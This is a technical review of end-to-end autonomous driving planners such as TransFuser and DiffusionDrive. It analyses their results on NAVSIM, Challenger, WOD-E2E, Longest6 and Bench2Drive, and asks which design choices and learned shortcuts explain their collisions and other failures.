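DiffusionDrive scores 84.2 on the ordinary test scenes, 66.7 in the first stage of the hard split and 40.5 in the second. The combined score is lower than either stage score because it multiplies the two. A planner that scored 84 in both stages would get a combined score of around 71.

Lane keeping drops the most, by about half. Some of this is unavoidable, since a car that starts 2 metres off its line cannot return to it immediately, and PDM-Closed also loses 26 points. But the two learned planners have far more collisions, and DiffusionDrive's share of plans that leave the drivable area nearly doubles, from 14% to 27%. *Not All History Helps* (2026) reports somewhat different figures for DiffusionDrive but a similar decline, with its time-to-collision score falling from 93.1 to 78.8.

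DiffusionDrive's advantage over LTF also shrinks, from 5.4 points in the first stage to 1.3 in the second. Its anchors and denoising help when the car starts where a human driver would be, but do little to help it recover from other positions.

The rule-based PDM-Closed scores 51.3, almost twice as much as DiffusionDrive, but it is given a map and the true positions of all road users, so it can't fail by overlooking a car or misjudging the edge of the road. Its score shows that the scenes are difficult even with perfect perception. On the public leaderboard in March 2026, the camera planner DrivoR came close to PDM-Closed, with 54.5 against 56.6. A network with no cameras scored 14.1, LTF 25.1, and a newer LTF from the *LEAD* project 31.9.

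PDM-Closed's two totals, 51.3 and 56.6, probably differ because they come from different versions of the evaluation code. Both sources report the same first-stage sub-scores but different values for several second-stage ones, and *Not All History Helps* distinguishes results of the original code from those of a corrected version. Small differences between papers therefore mean little on this benchmark.

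### Is it the position or the picture?

Rendered images have flaws, and a planner might fail because of these flaws rather than because of its position. Cao and colleagues checked this with an LTF trained only on real images. They rendered the first-stage scenes from the original camera positions and compared the results:

| Images | Accuracy of top-down map | EPDMS |
|---|---|---|
| Real, original position | 46.0 | 62.3 |
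| Rendered, original position | 37.6 | 61.0 |
| Rendered, displaced position | 36.9 | 44.2 |

Rendering alone made LTF's map of its surroundings noticeably worse but lowered its driving score by only 1.3 points. Moving the car lowered the score by another 16.8 points but hardly affected the map. This suggests that LTF perceived the scene about as well as before the move but planned worse from an unfamiliar position, which is the first step of compounding error.

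Cao and colleagues also compared the two-stage score with closed-loop driving in nuPlan, using 83 planners. The correlation was 0.89, a modest improvement over 0.83 for a single-stage test. However, all the planners received true object positions instead of camera images. The comparison also left out lane keeping, extended comfort and traffic lights, which nuPlan does not support, so it did not test the sub-score that falls most on the hard split.

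The two-stage test also covers only 8 seconds and gives the model one chance to correct course, so it cannot detect an error that builds up over half a minute.

### What simulated training data repaired

If planners fail because their training data contains no displaced positions, adding such positions should help. Tian and colleagues tested this directly. They moved the car in recorded training scenes, rendered what its cameras would have shown, and used PDM-Closed to produce a good trajectory from each new position. They then retrained the planners on a mixture of real and simulated scenes. These are the second-stage results before and after:

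| Second stage | LTF | DiffusionDrive |
|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | 47.9 → 58.3 | 46.4 → 60.8 |
| Driving direction | 85.6 → 91.6 | 84.4 → 92.9 |
| Progress | 83.8 → 93.0 | 85.9 → 92.1 |
| No at-fault collision | 79.4 → 85.5 | 80.1 → 86.4 |
| Drivable area | 69.0 → 66.9 | 72.8 → 72.1 |
| Extended comfort | 70.6 → 42.9 | 72.8 → 31.9 |
| Combined EPDMS (both stages) | 24.4 → 30.2 | 27.5 → 32.6 |

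Both planners got better at returning to their lane and driving in the right direction. They also collided less, although the size of DiffusionDrive's improvement is uncertain because a second table in the same paper gives 82.4 instead of 86.4. The 82.4 may be a copying error, since the row above it contains the same number.

The planners left the drivable area as often as before. GTRS-Dense, which used the same image encoder as the other two, stayed on the drivable area in 88.6% of second-stage plans without simulated data and 92.7% with it, so the cameras and scenes do not seem to be the limit. GTRS-Dense learns to predict the benchmark's sub-scores for a long list of fixed trajectories. A plausible explanation is that these sub-scores mark exactly which trajectories cross the edge of the drivable area, whereas a good example shows a planner where to drive but not how close that path came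 to the edge.

Comfort got much worse, probably because of the teacher. PDM-Closed itself scores very low on extended comfort, and the planners seem to have learned its abrupt changes of plan. Tian and colleagues also tried a gentler teacher, which looks up a human trajectory that leads back to the recorded path. With this teacher, DiffusionDrive kept more of its comfort (46.8) but gained less in lane keeping (53.8), and its combined score was 30.4.

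LTF stopped improving once there was as much simulated data as real data, while DiffusionDrive kept improving roughly linearly as more was added. Tian and colleagues attribute this to the variety of the added examples, because a planner with one output, like LTF, has to average over several good answers and DiffusionDrive does not.

Some of the gain may be specific to this test. The simulated training positions are spaced exactly like those in the hard split, up to 2 metres to the side in half-metre steps and 5 metres apart along the road, and the rendering method is closely related. The gains were smaller on ordinary scenes with real images, where DiffusionDrive rose from 84.2 to 85.9 and LTF from 81.5 to 84.4.

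### Adding an aggressive driver

A displaced starting position tests how a planner recovers from its own mistakes, while *Challenger* tests how it responds to another driver's. Xu, Li and colleagues took recorded scenes from nuScenes, picked one vehicle at random and gave it a new trajectory that interferes with the ego vehicle, for instance by cutting in, tailgating or blocking the lane.

A diffusion model trained on human driving proposes a batch of trajectories for this vehicle. A simple physical model then simulates the vehicle following each one, and a scoring function rewards getting close to the ego vehicle but penalises collisions and leaving the road. The method adds noise to the best trajectories, the diffusion model removes it, and the cycle repeats. Finally, a video generator renders the scene for six cameras. One scene takes about 14 minutes on four graphics cards.

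Xu and colleagues discard any scene in which the ego vehicle would hit something by following its recorded path. Driving exactly as the human did is therefore safe in all 156 remaining scenes, and none requires an evasive manoeuvre. A planner fails when its path or speed differs from the human's in a way that makes it hit the new vehicle.

They tested four camera-based planners on 3-second plans, using the versions trained on nuScenes. TransFuser was not among them. The table gives the share of plans that collide, averaged over the first one, two and three seconds, with the first second also shown separately:

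| Planner | Original video | Re-rendered, no changes | Aggressive driver | Aggressive driver, first second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.29% | 0.32% | 3.95% | 0.80% |
| VAD | 0.26% | 0.37% | 7.05% | 4.46% |
| SparseDrive | 0.107% | 0.156% | 1.026% | 0.029% |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.099% | 0.163% | 1.671% | 0.068% |

DiffusionDrive's collision rate on the harder scenes is 17 times as high as on the original recordings. Some of that increase comes from the generated video, so the re-rendered scenes are the better baseline, and the rate is about ten times as high as on those. Nearly all of the additional collisions come after the first second, so a car that replans many times a second might still avoid some of them.

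A rate of 1.7% can still mean collisions in many scenes, because each scene contains about 39 test moments. Xu and colleagues also counted how often a planner collides at least once in a scene, and published the percentage overlap between each pair of planners. Those percentages are consistent with UniAD failing in 81 of the 156 scenes, VAD in 96, SparseDrive in 94 and DiffusionDrive in 100. DiffusionDrive would then have at least one colliding plan in 64% of scenes.

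These counts also put the paper's claim about transfer in a different light. Xu and colleagues conclude that scenes which defeat one planner often defeat the others. DiffusionDrive fails in 63.0% of the scenes where UniAD fails and in 58.3% of those where VAD fails, but that is no more than its failure rate over all scenes. Only the overlap with SparseDrive, 85.1%, is clearly higher. UniAD and VAD form a second pair: VAD fails in 81.5% of UniAD's failures, compared with about 62% overall. There seem to be two pairs of planners with shared weaknesses, rather than one weakness common to all four. (This assumes that the overlap figures come from the same 156 scenes.)

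Xu and colleagues count overlap by scene rather than by manoeuvre, so it is unknown which manoeuvres transfer. They explain only two failures in detail, both by UniAD. In one, UniAD predicts that a vehicle overtaking on the right will turn right, and fails to yield. In the other, UniAD predicts that a vehicle on the left will continue straight, and does not slow down when that vehicle cuts in.

The aggressive driver also follows a fixed path and never reacts to the plan, which matters most for tailgating. The collision count includes contact with any object and, unlike NAVSIM's, has no exception for being hit from behind. A planner that slows down slightly more than the human did can therefore be counted as colliding with a tailgating car that a real driver would have stopped in time.

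### Rare events, rated by people

Challenger's dangerous situations are synthetic, whereas Waymo searched its own recordings for real ones. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin et al., 2025) describes 4,021 segments of 20 seconds each, with images from eight cameras. They include construction zones, pedestrians behaving unexpectedly, animals and debris on the road, and emergency vehicles. In a sample of 6.4 million miles, automatic filters kept 0.1% of the driving, and human reviewers kept about 30% of that, so such events make up roughly 0.03% of driving in total.

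Such events are difficult to score. The PDM score needs the position of every road user, which is hard to define for a flock of birds, and it gives zero for leaving the road even when that avoids a crash. Waymo therefore uses trained human raters. For each segment, they find the moment when the car has to make a decision and select three different 5-second trajectories from a computer-generated set. Each trajectory starts with 10 points. Raters deduct 2 for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time and 1 for unnecessary braking or inefficiency, and they can deduct more for combined faults. At least one of the three trajectories must be acceptable, with a score of 6 or more.

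The rater feedback score compares the planner's trajectory with these three. After 3 seconds, a plan may be up to 1 metre to the side of a rated trajectory and 4 metres ahead or behind and still receive its full score. After 5 seconds the limits are 1.8 and 7.2 metres. They apply at speeds of 11 metres per second or more and shrink to half at walking pace. Outside them, the score falls quickly:

$$s\times 0.1^{\,\max(r-1,\;0)},\qquad r=\max\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{lng}}}{\tau_{\text{lng}}},\frac{\Delta_{\text{lat}}}{\tau_{\text{lat}}}\right).$$

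Here $s$ is the raters' score, $\Delta_{\text{lng}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{lat}}$ are the distances from the rated trajectory along and across the road, and $\tau_{\text{lng}}$ and $\tau_{\text{lat}}$ are the limits. The planner's score is the best result from the three trajectories, averaged over the two times, with a minimum of 4.

Suppose the best trajectory has a score of 10 and the car is travelling at 40 km/h. A plan that is 1.5 metres to the side of that trajectory after 3 seconds has $r=1.5$ and gets $10\times0.1^{0.5}$, or 3.2. If it is 1.8 metres to the side after 5 seconds, it is just within the limit and gets 10. The final score is the average, 6.6. A half-metre drift would not lower the score at this speed.

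The minimum score of 4 makes the worst failures hard to see. In one example, the planner turns right when all three rated trajectories turn left, and it still receives 4 points. A planner could average 7.7 by being fairly good everywhere, or by being perfect in 62% of scenes and completely wrong in the other 38%. A safe plan that matches none of the three rated trajectories can also receive 4.

Xu and colleagues at Waymo list these results from the 2025 challenge and its leaderboard:

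| Planner | Type | Rater feedback score |
|---|---|---|
| Poutine | vision-language model | 7.986 |
| UniPlan | built on DiffusionDrive | 7.779 |
| HMVLM | vision-language model | 7.736 |
| DiffusionLTF | built on DiffusionDrive | 7.717 |
| AutoVLA | vision-language model | 7.556 |
| Swin-Trajectory | direct prediction of waypoints | 7.543 |

The test included DiffusionDrive's design only in two modified versions with their own training data. TransFuser does not appear under its own name, although the name DiffusionLTF suggests that this planner borrows from Latent TransFuser. Both versions rank in the middle of a group of planners with similar scores. The results are not broken down by type of event, so they don't show whether, for example, these planners have more trouble with debris than with cyclists.

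More varied training data seems to have helped the DiffusionDrive versions only a little. DiffusionLTF also trained on CARLA, NAVSIM and another Waymo dataset, and UniPlan also trained on nuPlan. Xu and colleagues suggest that vision-language models benefit more from mixed data because they reason in words before planning, but the entries differ in too many ways to test this. Poutine, for example, also trained by reinforcement learning with the rater feedback score as the reward, so part of its lead may come from training directly on the benchmark's metric.

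## Driving whole routes in the CARLA simulator

After a bad lane change in CARLA, the planner has to keep driving in the traffic it has just disrupted.

### TransFuser on Longest6

In 2022, Chitta and colleagues built the Longest6 benchmark from the six longest published routes in each of six CARLA towns, and used these 36 routes to compare TransFuser with other fusion methods. Each route has dense traffic, its own combination of weather and time of day, and scripted hazards such as a pedestrian stepping out from a hidden spot or a car running a red light.

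The table compares TransFuser with the rule-based expert it imitated:

| | TransFuser | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions with vehicles, per km | 2.45 | 0.28 |
| Collisions with pedestrians, per km | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Collisions with fixed objects, per km | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Red lights run, per km | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| Times blocked, per km | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Share of distance driven off the road | 0.04% | 0.00% |
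| Route completed | 93.4% | 88.7% |
| Driving score | 47.3 | 76.9 |

TransFuser hit another vehicle about every 400 metres, nearly nine times as often as the expert. It was much better at steering than at avoiding other vehicles, and it hardly ever left the road. It also completed more of the routes than the expert did.

The collisions clustered on a few routes. The average of 2.45 vehicle collisions per kilometre works out to 3.7 per route. If every route had that many, the penalty factor would be about $0.6^{3.7}$, or 0.15, but the actual average was 0.50. Chitta and colleagues trace the worst cases to multi-lane highways in dense traffic, where TransFuser failed to merge and had more than 20 collisions. A route with 20 vehicle collisions scores less than 0.01 out of 100, even if the car reaches the end. Overall, most collisions happened during lane changes and unprotected turns, where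 the car must cross traffic that has no signal to stop.

### Why turns and lane changes?

Both manoeuvres require information that the 2022 model doesn't receive. Its input covers only one moment, so it can't predict whether an approaching car will arrive before a turn is finished.

The most dangerous car during a lane change is often one approaching from behind. TransFuser learned to drive at about the expert's normal speed, which is only 4 metres per second. A car 12 metres back in the next lane, travelling at 10 metres per second, therefore draws level in 2 seconds. Until then, the car is outside the area that TransFuser's sensors cover.

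The training data probably made this worse. When the expert checks for future collisions, it considers only the front half of its car, because its forecasts don't account for faster cars behind it slowing down. It therefore has little reason to wait for a car approaching from behind, so its recordings presumably contain few examples of it doing so.

Chitta and colleagues did not test this explanation by adding earlier frames or rear sensors. LAV, a planner from the same year, learned to predict the paths of all nearby vehicles and had only 0.83 vehicle collisions per kilometre. But it completed just 70% of the route distance and got blocked more than four times as often, and a stationary car has fewer chances to hit anything. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners*, observed this trade-off in a system that corrects the plans of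 VAD, a camera-based planner. When they removed the term that rewards forward progress, collisions on 36 routes fell from 10 to 2, but completed routes also fell, from 22 to 15.

### An emergency stop that worked on familiar roads

TransFuser also tends to stall. If the car has not moved for 55 seconds, the controller makes it creep forward at 4 metres per second for 1.5 seconds. Without this, the best trained copy completed 78% of the route distance instead of 92%. The network receives no speed input, so it can't have learned to stay still by copying its current speed.

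Creeping could push the car into a vehicle ahead, so the hand-written braking rule, which checks a small rectangle in front of the car for laser points, can cancel it. Chitta and colleagues then tried applying this rule all the time, as an emergency stop. The table shows driving scores for single trained copies:

| | Longest6, rule only when creeping | Longest6, rule always on | Hidden routes, rule only when creeping | Hidden routes, rule always on |
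|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser | 42.5 | 49.5 | 50.6 | 41.9 |
| Latent TransFuser | 42.2 | 50.0 | 42.4 | 47.1 |

The rule raised TransFuser's score by 7 points on Longest6 but lowered it by nearly 9 on the hidden routes of the CARLA leaderboard. On the hidden routes it reduced infractions, raising the penalty factor from 0.68 to 0.77, but the car completed only 59% of the route distance instead of 74%. Latent TransFuser, the camera-only version, lost about as much route completion, but its score still rose because the rule had more infractions to prevent.

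The researchers had tuned the rectangle's size on Longest6, and conclude that the rule does not carry over to unfamiliar road layouts. One possible reason is that on a sharp bend or a slope, laser points from a barrier or the road itself fall inside the rectangle and stop the car unnecessarily. Scores vary a lot between runs, so the exact size of the loss is uncertain.

### A diffusion planner on the same routes

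*DiffE2E* (Zhao, Fan and colleagues, 2025) keeps TransFuser's sensor encoders and replaces its planning stage with a diffusion decoder. Unlike DiffusionDrive, it has no anchors. It starts from random noise and needs two denoising steps. The decoder also has outputs trained by ordinary supervision, including one that classifies the car's speed as braking, walking speed, slow or fast.

DiffE2E scored 83 on Longest6, compared with 47 for TransFuser and 69 for TransFuser++. TransFuser++ is the fairer comparison because it has the same image encoder and sensors as DiffE2E. DiffE2E's penalty factor of 0.86 matched the 2022 expert's, and it completed 96% of the route distance.

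Diffusion alone does not explain this lead. The model scored 82.9 when it generated some outputs by diffusion and others without it, compared with 70.1 when it used diffusion for all of them and 70.3 when it used none. The version without diffusion had a penalty factor of 0.86 and lost its points by completing less of the routes. The training method mattered even more. Training the encoders and the planner together instead of one after the other lowered the score to 18.2, and the car could barely keep to its lane.

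Zhao and colleagues use one right turn to illustrate how DiffE2E differs from TransFuser++. Both planners start to merge right before another vehicle appears. TransFuser++ keeps to its path and hits the vehicle, while DiffE2E drives straight on for a moment and merges once the vehicle has passed. The scene resembles the merges that TransFuser failed at in 2022, but a single selected example can't show how often DiffE2E succeeds at them.

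### Bench2Drive tests one scenario at a time

Bench2Drive's 220 short routes keep one failed merge from wiping out the score for everything else. They cover 44 kinds of scenario, or five routes for each kind on average, and every route counts towards one or more of five abilities:

- **Merging:** for example, pulling out of a parking space into traffic.
- **Overtaking:** passing a construction vehicle or a group of cyclists.
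- **Emergency braking:** stopping for a pedestrian who crosses the car's path.
- **Giving way:** making room for an emergency vehicle, or for an oncoming car that strays into the lane.
- **Traffic signs:** for example, halting at a stop sign and waiting for a gap.

The original TransFuser is not on the leaderboard that Jia and colleagues maintain for the benchmark, so TransFuser++ represents its design here. The table combines results from three papers. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues, 2026) introduces BevAD and lists results for most of the older planners. *TrajWAM* (Fang, Kezierbieke and colleagues, 2026) reports a result for DiffusionDrive alongside its own planner. *BridgeGuard* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides the figures for a modified DiffusionDrive.

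| Planner | How it plans | Driving score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAD | direct prediction | 42.4 | 15.0% |
| DiffusionDrive | denoises and ranks 20 anchors | 77.7 | 52.7% |
| DiffusionDrive, geometric version | the same, with a separate speed | 80.8 | 58.2% |
| TransFuser++ | direct prediction of path and speed | 84.2 | 67.3% |
| BridgeDrive | picks one anchor and refines it by diffusion | 86.9 | 72.3% |
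| BevAD-M | diffusion from random noise | 88.1 | 72.7% |
| TrajWAM | vision-language model | 91.5 | 75.5% |

TransFuser++ finishes 148 of the 220 routes without a disqualifying infraction and DiffusionDrive finishes 116, although both learned from the same rule-based expert, PDM-Lite. A diffusion planner therefore does not necessarily drive better than one that predicts a single plan. The top models' success rates are too close to rank them. Fang and colleagues calculate a 95% interval of 69% to 81% for their own model's success rate, and the rates of BridgeDrive and BevAD-M fall well within it.

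TrajWAM also takes about 3.5 seconds to produce a plan on a recent graphics card. CARLA pauses the traffic until the planner finishes, so this delay doesn't affect the score.

### BridgeDrive picks an anchor first

BridgeDrive uses the sensor encoders of TransFuser++ and, like DiffusionDrive, starts from typical trajectories, or anchors. But a classifier first picks one anchor, and the planner refines only that one. If the classifier picks the wrong manoeuvre, the planner has no other candidates to fall back on.

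The refinement is a diffusion bridge, a noising process that is fixed at both ends:

$$x_t=a_t\,x_{\text{anchor}}+b_t\,x_{\text{expert}}+c_t\,\epsilon .$$

$x_t$ ranges from the expert's path at the lowest noise level to the anchor at the highest. In between, it is a weighted mixture of the two plus random noise $\epsilon$. For example, if the anchor ends 12 metres to the left and the expert's path ends 13 metres to the left, with a weight of 0.5 each, the intermediate path ends around 12.5 metres to the left.

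DiffusionDrive is trained to predict the expert's trajectory from an anchor with added noise, so removing the noise does not simply reverse adding it. Holtz and colleagues avoided the procedure in their own planner for this reason.

BridgeDrive and TransFuser++ have the same sensors, training labels and expert, so BridgeDrive's new planning stage probably accounts for most of the 11 additional routes it completes successfully. Qiu and colleagues report a somewhat higher baseline for BridgeDrive, with a driving score of 88.0 and a success rate of 75.0%.

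### Correcting the path and leaving the speed alone

BridgeGuard gives a clue to why DiffusionDrive fails more often. Qiu and colleagues added a correction step to BridgeDrive and to the geometric DiffusionDrive without retraining either planner. A small extra network takes the planner's own top-down features and estimates, for any position and any moment in the near future, whether that position would be inside another road user. Its training target treats each road user as a rectangle with slightly rounded corners:

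$$d=\max\big(0,\ \arctan(-\Gamma)\big),\qquad \Gamma=\left(\frac{x}{a}\right)^8+\left(\frac{y}{b}\right)^8-1 .$$

Here $x$ and $y$ are the distances from the road user's centre along its length and width, and $a$ and $b$ are half its length and half its width. For a car 2 metres wide, $d=0.52$ at a point 0.9 metres to the side of the centre, and $d=0$ at 1.1 metres. At every denoising step, BridgeGuard bends the path in the direction that reduces the total. It adjusts a fitted curve rather than individual waypoints, which keeps the path smooth.

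The correction raised the success rate of the geometric DiffusionDrive from 58.2% to 74.1%, or 35 more routes. BridgeDrive gained only three routes and reached 76.4%. Both planners still fail about a quarter of the routes. The mathematical proof of safety applies only to an idealised version of the method.

BridgeGuard changes only the path and keeps the planned speed, so a different path was apparently enough to prevent many of DiffusionDrive's failures. The planner's features must already have contained enough information about the obstacles, because the correction used no additional sensor data. The difference in training is that the extra network learns from dangerous positions as well as safe ones, including positions along anchors that the expert didn't follow, whereas DiffusionDrive's own loss never penalises the shape of those candidates.

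### Failures by ability

The table gives success rates in percent for each ability. Holtz and colleagues trained BevAD-S on the usual set of routes and BevAD-M on 8,000 additional ones. Fang and colleagues do not break down DiffusionDrive's result by ability.

| Ability | TransFuser++ | BridgeDrive | BevAD-S | BevAD-M | TrajWAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | 58.8 | 63.5 | 55.8 | 71.7 | 75.0 |
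| Overtaking | 57.8 | 58.9 | 53.3 | 74.1 | 82.2 |
| Emergency braking | 83.3 | 88.3 | 63.3 | 75.6 | 65.0 |
| Giving way | 40.0 | 50.0 | 46.7 | 76.7 | 50.0 |
| Traffic signs | 82.1 | 89.0 | 60.9 | 75.4 | 77.4 |

TransFuser++ and BridgeDrive are good at braking and at traffic signs but fail about 40% of the merging and overtaking routes. Both manoeuvres depend on gaps in moving traffic, as the merges on Longest6 did. TransFuser++ now receives LiDAR data from behind the car and learns to predict the speeds of other vehicles, so it has more information than the 2022 model did. BridgeDrive's diffusion stage improves overtaking by only one point.

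The scores for giving way are less reliable. Those from single runs are all multiples of 10, which suggests that only ten routes test this ability. If so, TransFuser++ passed four of them and BridgeDrive passed five.

BevAD's six cameras cover all directions, and Holtz and colleagues credit this view for BevAD-M's lead in giving way. In one scenario, an emergency vehicle approaches quickly from behind on a highway, and BevAD-M moves into a slower lane to let it pass. BevAD-S has the same cameras but fails to move over, and its scores for merging and giving way are close to those of TransFuser++. A rear view seems to help only when the training data contains enough examples of how to use it.

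BevAD-M is worse than BridgeDrive at braking and traffic signs. It runs a red light in 19% of its failed routes, in one case after waiting for pedestrians to cross. Its other failures include late reactions, collisions while merging, and wrong exits on multi-lane roads. Holtz and colleagues attribute the wrong exits to its route input, which consists of commands such as "change lane" and often gives the planner too little guidance to move over in time.

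Fang and colleagues classify the 54 routes that TrajWAM failed. In 30 of them, the car never reached the destination. Twelve of those runs ended because the car left the route, 12 because it ran out of time, five because it got blocked and one because the software crashed. In the other 24, the car arrived but committed a disqualifying infraction on the way. Across all 54 routes, the car left the route in 21 and hit a vehicle in 13. TrajWAM works very differently from TransFuser and DiffusionDrive, so this pattern may not apply to them.

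### Steering errors and interaction errors

Holtz and colleagues trained versions of another model, BevAD, that differ in two design choices relevant to both TransFuser and DiffusionDrive. The planner either predicts a plan directly, as TransFuser does, or generates it by diffusion, and it outputs either waypoints at fixed time steps or a path with a separate speed.

Infractions on each route are counted in two categories. Static infractions are collisions with fixed objects and driving outside the lane, which mostly come from bad steering. Dynamic infractions are collisions with other road users, running red lights and missing stop signs, which mostly come from failing to slow down or stop.

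| Version of BevAD | Success rate | Static infractions per route | Dynamic infractions per route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, timed waypoints | 51.7% | 0.185 | 0.505 |
| Direct, path and speed | 57.4% | 0.055 | 0.447 |
| Diffusion, timed waypoints | 56.2% | 0.147 | 0.391 |
| Diffusion, path and speed | 59.4% | 0.094 | 0.423 |

Separating path and speed reduces steering errors most, by 70% in the direct planner. To see why, suppose the expert stops before a bend in half of all similar recordings and drives through it in the other half. The timed waypoints differ between the two cases, and a planner that averages them cuts the corner, because the average of a point before the bend and a point after it lies on the inside of the bend. Points placed every metre along the path are the same in both cases, so only the speed is uncertain.

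Diffusion mainly reduces dynamic infractions, presumably because it can choose between stopping and going instead of averaging them. It helps less when the model already predicts path and speed separately, lowering dynamic infractions by only 5%, compared with 23% when the model predicts timed waypoints. Holtz and colleagues call the two choices complementary, and combining them does give the highest success rate, but not the fewest infractions of either type. In all four versions, dynamic infractions are at least 2.7 times as common as static ones.

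Two other choices had larger effects. In training, the researchers randomly rotate the top-down grid by up to 22.5 degrees and shift it sideways by up to 0.75 metres, along with the expert's path, so the network has to learn to steer back from positions the expert never took. Without this step, errors compounded. The direct planner with separate path and speed had nearly six times as many static infractions (0.314 per route), and its success rate fell from 57.4% to 33.6%. In an open-loop test, its average distance from the expert's trajectory barely changed, from 1.43 to 1.47 metres.

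The other change limits how much of the scene the planner can attend to. BevAD's top-down grid has 10,000 cells. When the planner could attend to every cell separately, it succeeded on 36.4% of routes. Holtz and colleagues then hid the cells farthest to the left and right and merged the rest into 375 blocks of four by four cells, which raised the success rate to 57.4%. Open-loop error again hardly changed. Before the change, the attention maps had sharp peaks at distant and irrelevant places, and in one scene the planner barely attended to oncoming traffic. The researchers suspect the planner had memorised landmarks from the training routes and was using them as shortcuts.

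However, reducing detail sometimes lowered the success rate. It fell to 40.9% with blocks of five by five cells and to 40.4% with a grid that was coarse from the start. BevAD-M succeeded on 72.7% of routes whether it used two, five or ten denoising steps.

### Practising for the test

The main limit of these results is that the planners train on the same kinds of scenario that the benchmark tests. TransFuser++, BridgeDrive and BevAD learn from CARLA leaderboard routes cut into short pieces with one scenario each, which is also the format of Bench2Drive. Some scenarios appear six times in this training set and others 40 times. Holtz and colleagues warn that a planner can overfit to the fixed locations and to the similar behaviour of the other vehicles.

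To get more variety, they wrote a program that places CARLA's ready-made scenarios at suitable points in all of its towns and varies details such as the gaps between vehicles. Adding 8,000 of these routes raised BevAD's success rate from 55.3% to 72.7%. The diffusion version kept improving up to the largest dataset, while the direct version's gains slowed after about 8,000 training scenes. With fewer than 4,000 training episodes, the success rate was below 50% for every ability.

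The new routes vary where and when each scenario occurs, but the scenarios still come from CARLA's list. The improvement therefore shows that more training helps with new examples of familiar situations. BevAD-M learned to make way for an emergency vehicle after training on more examples, but its score doesn't show how it would react to a hazard that isn't on the list.

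## Changing the model to find which cues it relies on

Infraction counts show where a planner goes wrong, but not which part of its input caused the error. To find out, researchers change one input, one output or one part of the training and measure how the driving changes. Open-loop scores can't replace these experiments because, as *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) points out, a planner can reach a low error by exploiting accidental regularities in the data instead of interpreting the scene. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) lists three shortcuts that earlier studies found in learned planners: copying the expert's previous action, relying on the car's own motion, and depending on the target point. For TransFuser, dependence on the target point is the best documented of the three.

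### Steering at the next target point

Jaeger and colleagues trained two versions of TransFuser that differed in their route information. One received the usual target points, which lie in the centre of the lane, about 30 metres apart on average. The other received commands such as "follow the lane" or "turn right at the next junction", which contain no positions. Both drove 16 routes in two towns that were absent from the training data. (The researchers had rebuilt TransFuser with all-round LiDAR and an expert that drives twice as fast, so these scores differ from those of the 2022 model.)

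With commands instead of target points, route completion fell from 84% to 56%. The car left its route 0.86 times per kilometre, which never happened with target points. The driving score fell from 39 to 32, but scores varied by 8 or 9 points between training runs, so that drop could be due to chance. AIM, a simpler camera-only planner, showed the same pattern. Its route completion fell from 86% to 50%, while its driving score stayed about the same (26 and 27). A car that gets further has more opportunities to commit infractions.

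With target points, these planners stayed on course on long routes, although they had learned from fixed recordings and compounding error should have thrown them off. To find out why, Jaeger and colleagues forced the car out of its lane. The planned waypoints then led straight to the nearest target point, even though the training data contained no such situation. The expert's path always passes through the target points, so a network can lower its training loss by learning to steer towards them. When the researchers put the car on the pavement, the version with target points drove back to the lane and the version with commands got stuck.

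This shortcut helps when the target point is close but can fail when it is far away. If the car is 1 metre off centre and the next target point is 5 metres ahead, steering at it brings the car back to the middle of the lane, so each target point corrects the steering error that has built up. But if the road runs straight for 20 metres and then turns left, and the target point is 20 metres beyond the corner, the direct line to it leaves the road at 45 degrees. After 5 metres, the car is 3.5 metres too far to the left, a full lane width, and facing oncoming traffic. TransFuser made this kind of error in the scene where its path left the lane even though its road map was accurate.

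The shortcut also makes the planner dependent on an accurate map. CARLA's target points are placed exactly, but Jaeger and colleagues warn that target points may be less accurate on real roads.

### Why averaging the grid encourages the shortcut

TransFuser averages its final top-down grid over all 64 cells before planning. Suppose one of the numbers in each cell is 1 where there is road and 0 elsewhere, and the road ahead covers eight cells. The average is 8/64, or 0.125, whether the road bends left or right. The network can learn to preserve some of the layout by using different numbers for different places, but the target point reaches the waypoint network directly as two coordinates, so it is the easiest indication of direction to use.

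Jaeger and colleagues replaced the averaging with a transformer decoder. Each waypoint has its own query, which attends to the 64 cells, and each cell carries a code for its position. Collisions with static objects fell from 1.04 to 0.55 per kilometre. In CARLA these objects are only outside the lanes, so fewer collisions with them mean that the car stayed in its lane more often.

The researchers then added training images from a second camera, shifted sideways by up to a metre and rotated by up to 5 degrees, and converted the expert's path to the new viewpoint. Like BevAD's shifted grids, these images gave the network training examples of returning to the expert's path, and collisions with static objects fell further, to 0.10 per kilometre. The same augmentation had not increased how much of its routes the version with commands completed, so it does not fully replace the target points.

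Chitta and colleagues had earlier replaced averaging with attention and found no clear difference. The driving score was 54.2, within the range of their three copies of the full model. But their version collected the scene into a single attention token, so the planning stage still received only one vector. This probably explains why it helped less than a decoder that can attend to individual cells.

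Even with the decoder, the target point remains influential. In a version that received it as a token alongside the scene, it got 25% of the waypoint queries' attention on average, 16.5 times an equal share. That isn't necessarily too much, since the expert steered towards the same side as the target point 93% of the time and the final model did so 92% of the time. In ordinary driving, a planner that follows the road looks the same as one that follows the target point, so telling them apart required forcing the car out of its lane.

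Giving a model access to more of the scene can create other shortcuts. Holtz and colleagues hid the cells farthest to the left and right of the top-down grid in a trained version of BevAD, without retraining it. Its success rate on Bench2Drive rose from 36.4% to 41.4%. Hiding the same cells during training as well gave a similar rate of 42.0%. The planner had evidently been using those cells in a way that made it drive worse. On NAVSIM, the final BevAD scored only 0.7 points lower without the mask.

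### Slowing down by averaging

TransFuser often plans a speed that falls between its expert's four fixed speeds. For example, it slows down as it approaches a green light, which might turn red before the car gets there. Slowing down makes some collisions less likely because braking distance grows with the square of speed. A car braking from 16 km/h needs less than a third of the distance it needs from 29 km/h.

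To find out how much this helps, Jaeger and colleagues separated the path from the speed. The new version predicts points at fixed distances along the path and a probability for each of the expert's four speeds. They then tried two ways of choosing the speed: taking the most likely one, or averaging the speeds weighted by their probabilities. If the network gives a probability of 55% to 29 km/h and 45% to stopping, the first method chooses 29 km/h and the second 16 km/h. If the probability of stopping exceeds a threshold, normally 50%, the controller brakes fully.

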